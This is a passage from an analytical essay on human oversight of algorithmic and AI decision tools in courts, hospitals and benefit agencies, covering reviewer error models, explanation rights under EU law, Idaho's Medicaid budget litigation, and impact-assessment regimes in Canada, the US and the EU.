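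The Northwell figures do not show what share of the software's errors radiologists caught. If a radiologist accepted a wrong answer from the software, as happens in automation bias, the study counted the scan as an agreement and no specialist reviewed it. The finding that radiologists were right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements therefore excludes any errors they accepted.

### A model of review

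A simple formula separates the good a reviewer does from the harm. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Then:

*final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f*

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but introduces 19 new ones by changing correct outputs. That leaves 49 errors, so the review lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%.

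The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | *e* | *d* | *f* | Final error | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | 2% | 4.9% | 51% |
| Reviewer catches more errors | 5% | 80% | 2% | 2.9% | 68% |
| Reviewer spoils fewer correct outputs | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 81% |
| Both | 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 89% |
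| Reviewer more suspicious, but no more skilled | 5% | 60% | 4% | 5.8% | 44% |
| Same reviewer, better system | 1% | 40% | 2% | 2.6% | 17% |

Wrong changes matter so much because correct outputs are far more common than errors. For the same reason, telling reviewers to be more vigilant can backfire. In the fifth row, the reviewer catches 50% more errors than at the start, but she also distrusts twice as many correct answers, and the result is worse than no review. She would need better information or more skill to raise *d* without raising *f*.

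The last row may help explain the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. When a system improves but its reviewers don't, the reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that they could wrongly change. In practice, though, reviewers might learn to override a better system less often. If the law bars overrides, as it does for funding levels in Australian home care, *d* and *f* are both zero and the final error rate is *e*.

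In a yes-or-no task, review lowers the error rate when more than half of the overrides are right, that is, when *ed* is greater than *(1 − e)f*. Northwell's radiologists were right in about 628 of their 708 disagreements with the software and wrong in about 80. Letting them overrule it therefore prevented a net 548 errors compared with using the software alone, or 1.7 per 100 scans. On the earlier figures, the net reduction was 1.2 per 100 scans.

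The formula weights all errors equally, but a missed clot can kill, while a false alarm usually means unnecessary blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. A hospital might accept a few more false alarms to catch one more clot.

### Measuring the share of errors caught

An agency can work out the net effect of review from the overrides alone if someone can tell which were right. To measure *d*, it also has to find the errors that nobody noticed. Northwell could do this by having specialists reread a random sample of the 31,793 scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed. If 1% of those shared readings were wrong, the radiologists would have missed 318 errors and caught 628 out of 946, or 66%. If none were wrong, they would have caught all 628 errors. Utah's review of 250 renewals also leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.

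Doctors can find many of these errors when patients come back, and can learn from them as well as count them, but this feedback is incomplete. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, only 3.8% of patients whose first scan had used AI had another scan within 30 days, and those patients were probably not typical. When the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot and the software had not, neither found a clot in 54% of the repeat scans. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but in other patients treatment may have cleared the clot.

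Benefit agencies can measure *d* fairly well for questions such as income, by checking a random sample of approved cases with employers. Measuring it is harder for judgments about whether someone can work, because two competent assessors may disagree.

Courts can do something similar for narrow tasks. They could remove an important passage from an AI summary of a closed case, give judges the summary and the original transcript, and count how many notice the omission. For bail, a randomised trial like the one in Dane County can at least estimate the change in a judge's error rate.

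For most of what a trial decides, nobody has the correct answers to compare the decisions with. If a tool rated witnesses' credibility and judges overrode it in a tenth of cases, the court could count the overrides, but it would not know *e*, *d* or *f*. A high override rate could mean that judges were catching the tool's mistakes or adding their own.

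## Reasons and appeals for the person affected

When a reviewer misses an error, the person affected may be the last one who can catch it. A claimant knows which weeks she worked, and a patient knows that the scar on his scan comes from an old operation. To use that knowledge, they have to find out that software was involved and why the decision was made, see the evidence, and get a review from someone who can change the result. If the mistake has already done harm, they may also want compensation.

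### Learning that software was involved

A claimant who thinks an official misjudged her will probably write to the agency about her circumstances. If she knew that a program had averaged her income, she would send payslips instead.

EU and British data protection law requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, but this duty generally doesn't cover decisions that software only helps an official make. From December 2027, the AI Act will narrow this gap by requiring organisations to tell people if a system listed in its Annex III is used to make, or help make, decisions about them.

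Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a patient whose doctor skimmed a message and missed an error won't know that software wrote it. Litigants in England may not find out that a judge used AI either, because judges generally have no duty to describe their preparatory work.

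Publishing documents about a system doesn't necessarily help the people it affects. Canada has published an impact assessment and a peer review of software that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The applicants still couldn't tell how officials had reached decisions, and tried to work it out by comparing their cases. People who post on Reddit may be unusually frustrated, but the official documents gave them little they could use.

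### The €10 phone contract

The EU's leading ruling on explanations of automated decisions came from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

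In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that someone subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. It may be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

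That last suggestion would work well for many benefits. Suppose an agency told a disabled woman that her care budget would be €4,000 higher if the assessor had recorded that she needs help eating. If she does need that help, she would know immediately what to challenge.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that an organisation making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This gives people more access than Loomis had in Wisconsin, where the scoring method stayed secret, but the regulator or court may still withhold some of the information.

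Getting an explanation can also take a long time. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself properly, and that decision became final. More than five years later, the courts were still working out what the company had to tell CK.

### Article 86 and its limits

The ruling in CK's case applies to decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

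The new right in Article 86 could help a claimant whose benefit an officer stopped after a fraud model flagged her, since the GDPR right may not apply if the officer properly investigated. But AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the view that the new right may add little in practice to its GDPR equivalent. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

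The right also covers only systems on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. A tool that reads head scans is high-risk as a medical device rather than through Annex III, so a patient can't use Article 86 to ask about it. A claimant also can't use it to ask about a benefit formula that isn't AI, or a document summariser that the filter exempts from the high-risk rules.

An explanation could meet the wording of Article 86 without being much use. An agency might tell a claimant that a model flagged her claim and an officer then found undeclared income. She still wouldn't know which income the officer meant, or whether it was hers. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That is a sensible reading, but Article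 86 doesn't entitle anyone to see the evidence or have a new decision.

It is unclear when the right under Article 86 begins. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, but Article 86 is not in that part of the Act. A claimant could argue that she already has the right, and an agency could reply that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. The agency probably has the better argument, because the right depends on the classification.

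### Idaho's secret budget formula

A case from Idaho shows how much evidence people may need. Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for support that lets disabled people live at home instead of in an institution. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho received this support. An assessor visited each person every year and filled in a form, and software calculated a budget from the answers.

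The software began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments. Courthouse News reported that the state had cut the starting figure from $54,965.

People received a letter with their new budget but no explanation of why it had fallen. When they asked, the state said the reasons were "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case history by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them. They could look at the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities, but couldn't copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. A few points in that booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

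Claimants sued in 2012. A federal judge blocked the cuts, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2015. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho then found that both the formula and the appeal process violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. To decide which procedures were due, the judge weighed what claimants stood to lose, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the cost to the state.

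The risk of error was high. The state started with 3,512 people's records to build the formula but could use only 733. One of the faulty records gave a person's budget as $24 million. Officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but had never checked how many. They also knew they should recalculate the formula every year, but hadn't done so.

Appeals did little to correct this. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined in writing, and people who lost weren't told why. The hearing officer had no power to change a budget.

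The judge gave the state 90 days to produce plans to:

- let people see the parts of the scoring booklet they needed and use them at a hearing
- make sure that everyone had a suitable person to help with an appeal
- define "health and safety" and say what evidence would satisfy it
- improve the formula and test it regularly.

He also approved a preliminary settlement that would open the state's budget methods to the public. He rejected a new version of the budget letter, which would have let an assessor tick a box saying that she had "verified" an improvement in someone's abilities without explaining how.

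The claimants won, but they still don't have a fair formula. The state then chose an assessment tool whose publisher doesn't let recipients see the manual. In 2023 a judge refused to allow this secrecy, saying it "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reported. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to help the two sides agree on a replacement. News From The States reported in 2026 that the planned budget tool had never come into use. According to a later order of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, the claimants' lawyers say the state has stalled, while the state blames unforeseen problems.

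### Evidence that people can test

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that explanations alone seldom enable people to challenge a decision. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't tell whether it is right. To find out, she needs to check the data, compare her treatment with that of similar people, or see how the score changes when the data changes.

Stewart would give people a right to run such tests themselves. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a copy of the system version that assessed her, submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores. In one invented example, a hiring program gives a 58-year-old engineer a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Under the ruling in CK's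 case, by contrast, the organisation can choose which changes to tell the person about.

To support the argument, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the resolved disputes, people with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, while people without access succeeded in one of 11. People who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost all four of their cases.

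As Stewart acknowledges, these figures don't show that access helps people win. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and judges may be readier to order disclosure in them. The coding also exaggerates the contrast. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people with a good case. One researcher did all the coding, and some totals differ between tables.

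The proposal is still attractive, and it would have helped in Idaho. A woman whose assessor had recorded that she needed "assistance" with using the toilet could have entered "total support" and seen the budget rise. But she could not have discovered that the state had built the formula from a fifth of its records, because testing a program's responses doesn't show whether they are justified. The claimants' lawyers learned about the records by questioning the state's analyst under oath. People therefore also need to be able to see how the agency built and checked its system, or to have someone who can examine that information for them.

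### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

Agencies often object that people who understand a system can manipulate it. The publisher of Idaho's scoring booklet similarly warned of "teaching to the test". The judge thought that restricting use of the material by court order and giving access to only the relevant pages would deal with most of the problem.

The objection is weak where someone checks the facts. If a claimant learns that needing help with eating raises her budget, she could exaggerate her need, but the assessor can watch her eat. Much of what determines a benefit is already published in regulations.

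It is stronger for fraud checks, which may work only because fraudsters don't know what triggers them. Stewart replies that 50 tests can't reveal the workings of a system with dozens of inputs, and that housing campaigners in the United States have sent matched test applicants to landlords since 1968 without widespread gaming. But a fraudster doesn't need to understand the whole system. Suppose a model flags claims when declared savings exceed some secret amount below £16,000. A fraudster could find that amount to the nearest pound in 14 tests by halving the range each time, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

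Stewart accepts that fraud detection needs different treatment, and suggests that licensed representatives test the system on people's behalf, perhaps after a delay. An agency could go further once it has finished investigating, by showing a claimant the data that led to the flag while keeping the thresholds secret. She could then point out any data that belonged to someone else.

### Getting a fresh decision

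Good evidence is useful only if somebody can act on it. The table compares what usually happens in each field, though details vary by country.

| | Party to a court case | Patient | Benefit claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The judge gives them in the judgment | The clinician explains, and the patient can ask for the records | The agency sends a letter, often in standard wording |
| Who looks again | A higher court, mainly for legal errors | Another doctor | Usually the agency, then a tribunal |
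| In the meantime | The ruling usually stands, and a detained defendant stays in custody | The illness may get worse | Payment may stop |
| Compensation | Rare, because judges are generally immune | Possible, if poor care caused harm | Usually arrears only |

A party to a court case gets the fullest reasons. She can challenge them on appeal without knowing whether the judge used AI, because a judgment that ignores her best argument can be appealed whoever or whatever drafted it. But appeal courts rarely reconsider which witness to believe, so they are unlikely to correct a wrong impression the judge got from an AI summary.

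Patients have some control before treatment because they can refuse it. In Britain, doctors must tell patients about significant risks and reasonable alternatives, but it is less clear when they must mention that software read a scan. A second opinion can be quick and doesn't require proof that anyone made a mistake. For the opinion to be independent, the second doctor should look at the scan before seeing the software's answer or the first doctor's report.

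A British benefit claimant normally has to ask the department to reconsider its decision before appealing to an independent tribunal. The tribunal can replace the decision with its own, which makes it much more useful than Idaho's hearing officers were. Reconsideration is faster, but it is little use if the second official sees only the same wrong data.

### Compensation

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the care fell below a proper standard and that this caused the harm. Both can be difficult to show if a doctor reasonably relied on a tool that was usually right. New EU product liability rules will help with products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The rules cover injury and damaged property but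 not purely financial loss, so they won't help someone who wrongly lost a benefit.

The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for harm from unlawful data processing, but a claimant has to bring a case and prove the harm. Group claims are more realistic when one error affects thousands. Australia's Robodebt settlement of 2021 included A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. That averages about A$260 for each of the 433,000 people affected, before legal costs. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

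### Who appeals

Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the 3.2 million refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2023, according to KFF, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed. The share of all refusals that appeals corrected was therefore

*0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 9.6%*

or about 306,000. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million. If more than about 11% of those were also wrong, more people lost out by not appealing than won by appealing.

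As with Australia's aged care reviews, a high reversal rate doesn't mean that most decisions are wrong. Idaho once let people ask a human to reconsider the budget that software had set for them. Of the budgets reconsidered, 62% went up, yet officials thought only 10% to 15% of all budgets were too low. Idaho later abolished reconsideration, which had given people a remedy and provided the best evidence that the formula was failing.

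The people who most need to appeal may have the most trouble doing so. Almost 39% of the people in Idaho's programme had no legal guardian, and 859 had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. One support worker told the court that most of her clients couldn't read the budget letter. An appeal took many hours of collecting medical reports, followed by a hearing of two to four hours. When lawyers asked a state manager how the department made sure people without help could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The state now promises to pay and train support workers to help, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

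The lawsuit cost far more than any of these people could afford. By March 2016 the judge had awarded their lawyers more than $400,000 in fees, which the state had to pay because the claimants were winning.

Whether people can wait for an appeal depends partly on what happens to them in the meantime. In 1970 the US Supreme Court required welfare agencies to hold a hearing before stopping payments to people in severe need, but six years later it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. Medicaid recipients can generally keep their existing services if they ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect. If they lose, the state may make them repay the cost, which could deter someone with a good case. The Idaho claimants kept their old budgets for years because a judge had blocked the cuts. A defendant who appeals against a refusal of bail usually waits in jail.

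## Supervision of the bodies that use AI

An appeal can correct the decision in one person's case, but it usually leaves the software running for everyone else. The poor data behind Idaho's budget formula came to light only through a federal lawsuit. Some governments now try to find such faults earlier. They require an institution to assess a tool before using it, publish the result and withdraw the tool if it fails. But in most of these schemes, the institution that wants the tool also writes the assessment.

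### Canada's four levels

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments, but not the courts or the hospitals and social assistance offices that the provinces run. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It also applies to software that only follows fixed rules, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt, which the AI Act probably would not.

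A department must complete the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when it starts designing a system and again just before launch, and then publish the final results. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

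The next table shows the main requirements at each level in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effect of a decision | Brief and reversible | Short-term, probably reversible | Ongoing, hard to reverse | Permanent |
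| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
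| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The distinction between Levels II and III matters most to a claimant, because at Levels I and II the directive allows software to refuse her benefit without anyone reading her file, if other law permits it.

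### Scoring a disability benefit tool

In this example, a hypothetical model reads medical reports and recommends whether someone should keep a disability benefit. The maximum scores below come from the current questionnaire, but the model's scores are invented.

| Area of risk | Maximum | This tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as whom it serves | 22 | 12 |
| System, such as who built it | 17 | 9 |
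| Algorithm, such as whether anyone can explain its output | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact on rights, health and income | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

*90 ÷ 169 ≈ 53%, which is Level III*

The department then adds up its mitigation points, which it earns for things like consultations, audit trails and a privacy assessment. If it has at least 80% of the 77 available, it deducts 15% from the risk score. With 62 mitigation points, this tool qualifies:

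*0.85 × 90 ÷ 169 ≈ 45%, which is Level II*

With 61 mitigation points, the tool would have stayed at Level III. A single point therefore determines whether a human must make the final decision and whether the head of the department must approve the system. The same is true of any tool with a risk score between about 86 and 99. It is reasonable to give departments credit for safeguards, but here the credit removes the safeguard that a claimant would probably value most, even though losing the benefit by mistake would harm her just as much as before.

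The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is sensible for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it doesn't know it has, but on the risk questions it means that unknown risks are scored as low ones. If the department in this example didn't know the answers to data questions worth six points, its score would fall to 84, or just under 50%, and the tool would be at Level II without any deduction.

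Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 points to a machine-learning tool that helps recalculate unemployment benefits, and placed it at Level I. A similar tool, which prioritizes recalculations likely to change someone's benefit, got only 27 points but was placed at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The departments probably used different versions of the questionnaire, which has grown from 51 risk questions to 65. Both totals would fall in Level I on today's scale, though the newer questions might add points. At Level I, the department doesn't have to tell claimants about the tool, so they may never find out if a model delayed their money by putting them at the back of the queue.

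### Who checks the answers

A peer reviewer's first job is to check whether the answers in the impact assessment support the assigned impact level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says reviewers should normally have at least five years' relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest. It also warns departments against reviewing each other's systems as a mutual favour. The department must publish the review, or a summary of it, before the system launches.

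But the department chooses the reviewer and may pay her. She doesn't have to reproduce the system's outputs, and she can't stop the launch, because a senior official in the department considers her report and decides whether to go ahead. Also, only systems that score Level II or higher need a reviewer, so a tool wrongly scored as Level I doesn't get the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

That leaves the Treasury Board's own officials, who maintain the questionnaire, help departments fill it in and oversee compliance. Their *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2024) proposed that departments send them a signed compliance summary before launch. The directive already requires the government to keep the right to test proprietary software that departments license and to let outsiders audit it, a right that Loomis and the Idaho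 claimants lacked.

Public records are useful only if they are current. Employment and Social Development Canada, the federal benefits department, developed a tool that uses border records to pick out pensioners who may have been abroad too long to keep their payments. Its entry in the government's register, Service Canada's *Old Age Security Extended Absence Leave Prioritization* (2024), stated that the assessment would be updated before launch, and a copy from April 2026 still described the tool as not yet in production. Yet the department's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* lists it among nine systems that the department "currently employs". A pensioner can't tell from these pages whether the tool has since gone live or one of the pages is wrong.

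Veterans Affairs Canada uses a newer AI tool to summarise medical and service records in disability claims. The department says that a trained employee always reviews the file and decides. However, the employee can approve a claim from the summary alone and has to read the whole file only before refusing, so readers need to know more than that a human decides. This is a defensible way to speed up approvals, and the decision letter tells veterans that AI helped. The department published its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* of the tool in February 2026.

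### Article 27 and the EU register

Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete a fundamental rights assessment before first using a system listed in Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The assessment describes how and how often the system will be used, who is likely to be affected, what could harm those people, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It doesn't include a score. The body or company then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

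Courts and benefit agencies will have to do this once the high-risk rules apply. A hospital generally won't have to for a scan-reading tool, because that tool is classed as high-risk as a medical device. This omission is strange, since the people who certify the device can't tell whether a particular hospital plans to give its radiologists ten seconds per scan.

Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them, with a summary of the Article 27 findings. Much of the database will be public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. The restriction makes some sense for methods that suspects could evade, but it also hides the systems used on people who have the least power to question them.

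Article 27 has better questions than Canada's questionnaire about the people affected and how staff will use the tool, but Canada publishes more of the answers. Neither requires an agency to get agreement from anyone outside government before it starts using the tool.

### The American deadline

American federal agencies had to meet similar rules by 3 April 2026 or stop using any AI that didn't comply. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers the executive branch but not the courts. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. As in the EU, a system can belong to this category even if a human is involved in the process. The memorandum doesn't cover software that only follows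 human-written rules, so it would not have applied to Robodebt's averaging.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test it before use, by querying it from outside if the vendor won't share the code.
2. Write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor it for harm and for changes in performance.
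4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these in writing if following it would make people less safe overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. The National Archives says it will allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a claimant can't sue an agency for skipping a test.

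FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, its report on what happened when the deadline passed. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review wasn't finished.

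Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools. Both changes may well be correct, since searching records or drafting text seldom decides anyone's rights. Several departments had posted no update and did not reply, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, whose agencies run Medicare and regulate medical devices.

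The waivers that critics had watched for were rare. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool that wasn't high-impact. An agency that can reclassify a system has little need for a waiver, so the number of reclassified systems is a better indicator of compliance than the number of waivers.

### Three kinds of supervisor

Once a tool is in use, the three fields depend on very different people to notice that it is failing.

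| | Courts | Medical devices | Benefit agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually approves the tool | The judiciary | A regulator or notified body | The agency itself |
| Who monitors it | The judiciary | The manufacturer and the hospital | The agency, with occasional audits |
| Who can stop it | The judiciary | The regulator, manufacturer or hospital | The agency, ministers, parliament or a court |
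| How outsiders tend to learn of a fault | An appeal or a newspaper | An incident report | Complaints, an audit or a lawsuit |

An advantage of device regulation is that someone must report harm even if no victim complains. In the EU, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if a patient died. American hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. A regulator can then connect a bleed missed at one hospital with a bleed missed at another. But reporting depends on somebody recognising that the software was involved. If a radiologist accepts the software's incorrect finding of "no haemorrhage", the hospital may record a human error or nothing at all.

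Benefit agencies rarely have to send such reports to an outside regulator, but their supervisors can be very effective when they investigate. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* examined 60 American veterans' claims for high blood pressure and found inaccurate or inconsistent determinations in 16 of them. The software's summary sheets also left out blood pressure readings that staff needed. The Inspector General's office recorded the recommendation to fix the sheets as implemented in December 2025. A single veteran's appeal would probably not have led to this change.

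Legislators can also ask awkward questions about an agency's figures. At a hearing in April 2026, Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that the veterans' department reported 94% accuracy when it counted each issue in a claim separately, but only 83.31% when it counted whole claims, according to Government Executive (2026). The two figures are compatible. If a claim raises three issues and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

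*0.94³ ≈ 0.83*

As officials said, the first measure shows in more detail where mistakes occur, and it is better for repairing the process. But a veteran wants to know whether the decision on her claim is right, so a supervisor should ask for both measures.

### The Ombudsman and the aged care tool

In April 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool that sets funding for home care. The inquiry covered how officials made, communicated and reviewed decisions, but did not directly examine the algorithm. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that critics compared this to auditing wrong answers without checking the formula.

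The criticism is well founded, because complaints, like requests for review, are a poor sample of errors. HelloCare also reports that some families were afraid to ask for a review in case it reduced their funding, and that a review could take up to 90 days. An investigator who reads only complaints will hear little from these people. She also can't tell from complaints alone whether the weights in the equations are reasonable, because that requires data on everyone assessed.

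Complaints can expose a bad rule. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners worried that officials might be unable to override the assessment tool and stressed the need for human oversight. The Ombudsman later urged the government to allow a human override, according to EconoTimes. The inquiry therefore addressed the critics' main objection to the tool's design. It could not force a change, because an Australian ombudsman can investigate, recommend and report to Parliament but cannot order a department to rewrite its software.

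Robodebt shows the risk of relying on this kind of supervision. The Ombudsman investigated that scheme too, and reported in April 2017 without finding it unlawful. The scheme continued for more than two years after the report. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation. An ombudsman needs the technical staff and legal power to test a department's account of its own software. The office does have relevant knowledge. In March 2025 it published a *Better Practice Guide* on automated decisions, which includes a chapter on whether an automated system is suitable at all. The framework that Australia's Attorney-General is preparing could give an auditor the power to apply such advice before a system is launched.

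### An outside supervisor for court software

Courts have the least outside supervision, mainly because a government that controlled judges' software could influence their decisions. An inspector who could read a judge's prompts might also learn what she was thinking before she ruled.

Under EU law, data protection authorities may not supervise how courts process personal data when the courts are acting in their judicial capacity. The AI Act provides for outside supervision of high-risk AI systems used by courts, by a data protection authority or a similarly independent body, but that supervision must not affect judicial independence or interfere with judges' work on cases. It is not yet clear how much a supervisor could demand to see.

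There is also a strong case for outside supervision. The English judiciary's steering group promotes and polices the tools it approves, and litigants have no way to check its tests. Few judges are experts in measuring software errors. Judicial independence should protect judges' decisions from pressure, but it does not seem to require keeping secret how often a transcription program mistranscribes people with strong accents.

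The two concerns mostly involve different information. An outside body could test a tool on closed or invented cases, publish its error rates and require the vendor to report faults, while records of what a judge typed stayed within the judiciary. The courts would still decide whether to use the tool. The supervisor would have to be independent of ministers and include people who understand trials as well as software. Utah's oversight board of AI specialists, which had no doctors, shows how easily a government can leave out people who know the field where the tool is used.

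Canada's directive is another possible model. It excludes the Auditor General and other watchdogs that report to Parliament, but lets them agree to adopt its requirements. A court could similarly commit to publishing assessments and outside reviews, but a court with a troublesome tool could decline to do so.

### Whether assessments change anything

Institutions could use many of these assessments to approve what they have already decided to buy. In Canada the department scores itself, in the United States the independent reviewer works for the same agency, and in the EU an agency can start using a system as soon as it has submitted its form. Green's proposal would let the public or an elected body refuse the system. Assessments can also miss harms that nobody thought to score. Das and colleagues argue that Canada's assessment of its visa-sorting software does not adequately capture how waiting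 affects applicants and their families.

However, the American deadline coincided with agencies pausing, retiring or withdrawing systems, and a requirement to comply or stop using a system gives staff who already had doubts a reason to act. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who criticised the agencies that were late, told FedScoop that without such measures some of the riskiest tools would have no real oversight. Most of the practices also survived a change of president, so agencies had known roughly what to expect since March 2024.

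Whether the assessments found anything wrong is less clear. An agency might retire a tool because testing showed that it misjudged people, because hardly anyone used it, or because it wasn't worth the paperwork, and outsiders can seldom tell which from the inventories. Amsterdam's decision to abandon its fraud model is better evidence because outsiders could see the results behind it. The blood pressure audit is also better evidence because the inspectors looked at actual claims.

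A questionnaire can include an instruction to do such tests, but a supervisor learns very little from the answer "yes, we tested it". She needs the error rate, the number of cases it is based on and the result that would have made the agency stop. Agencies that have done the tests could easily add these three figures to the forms they already publish.
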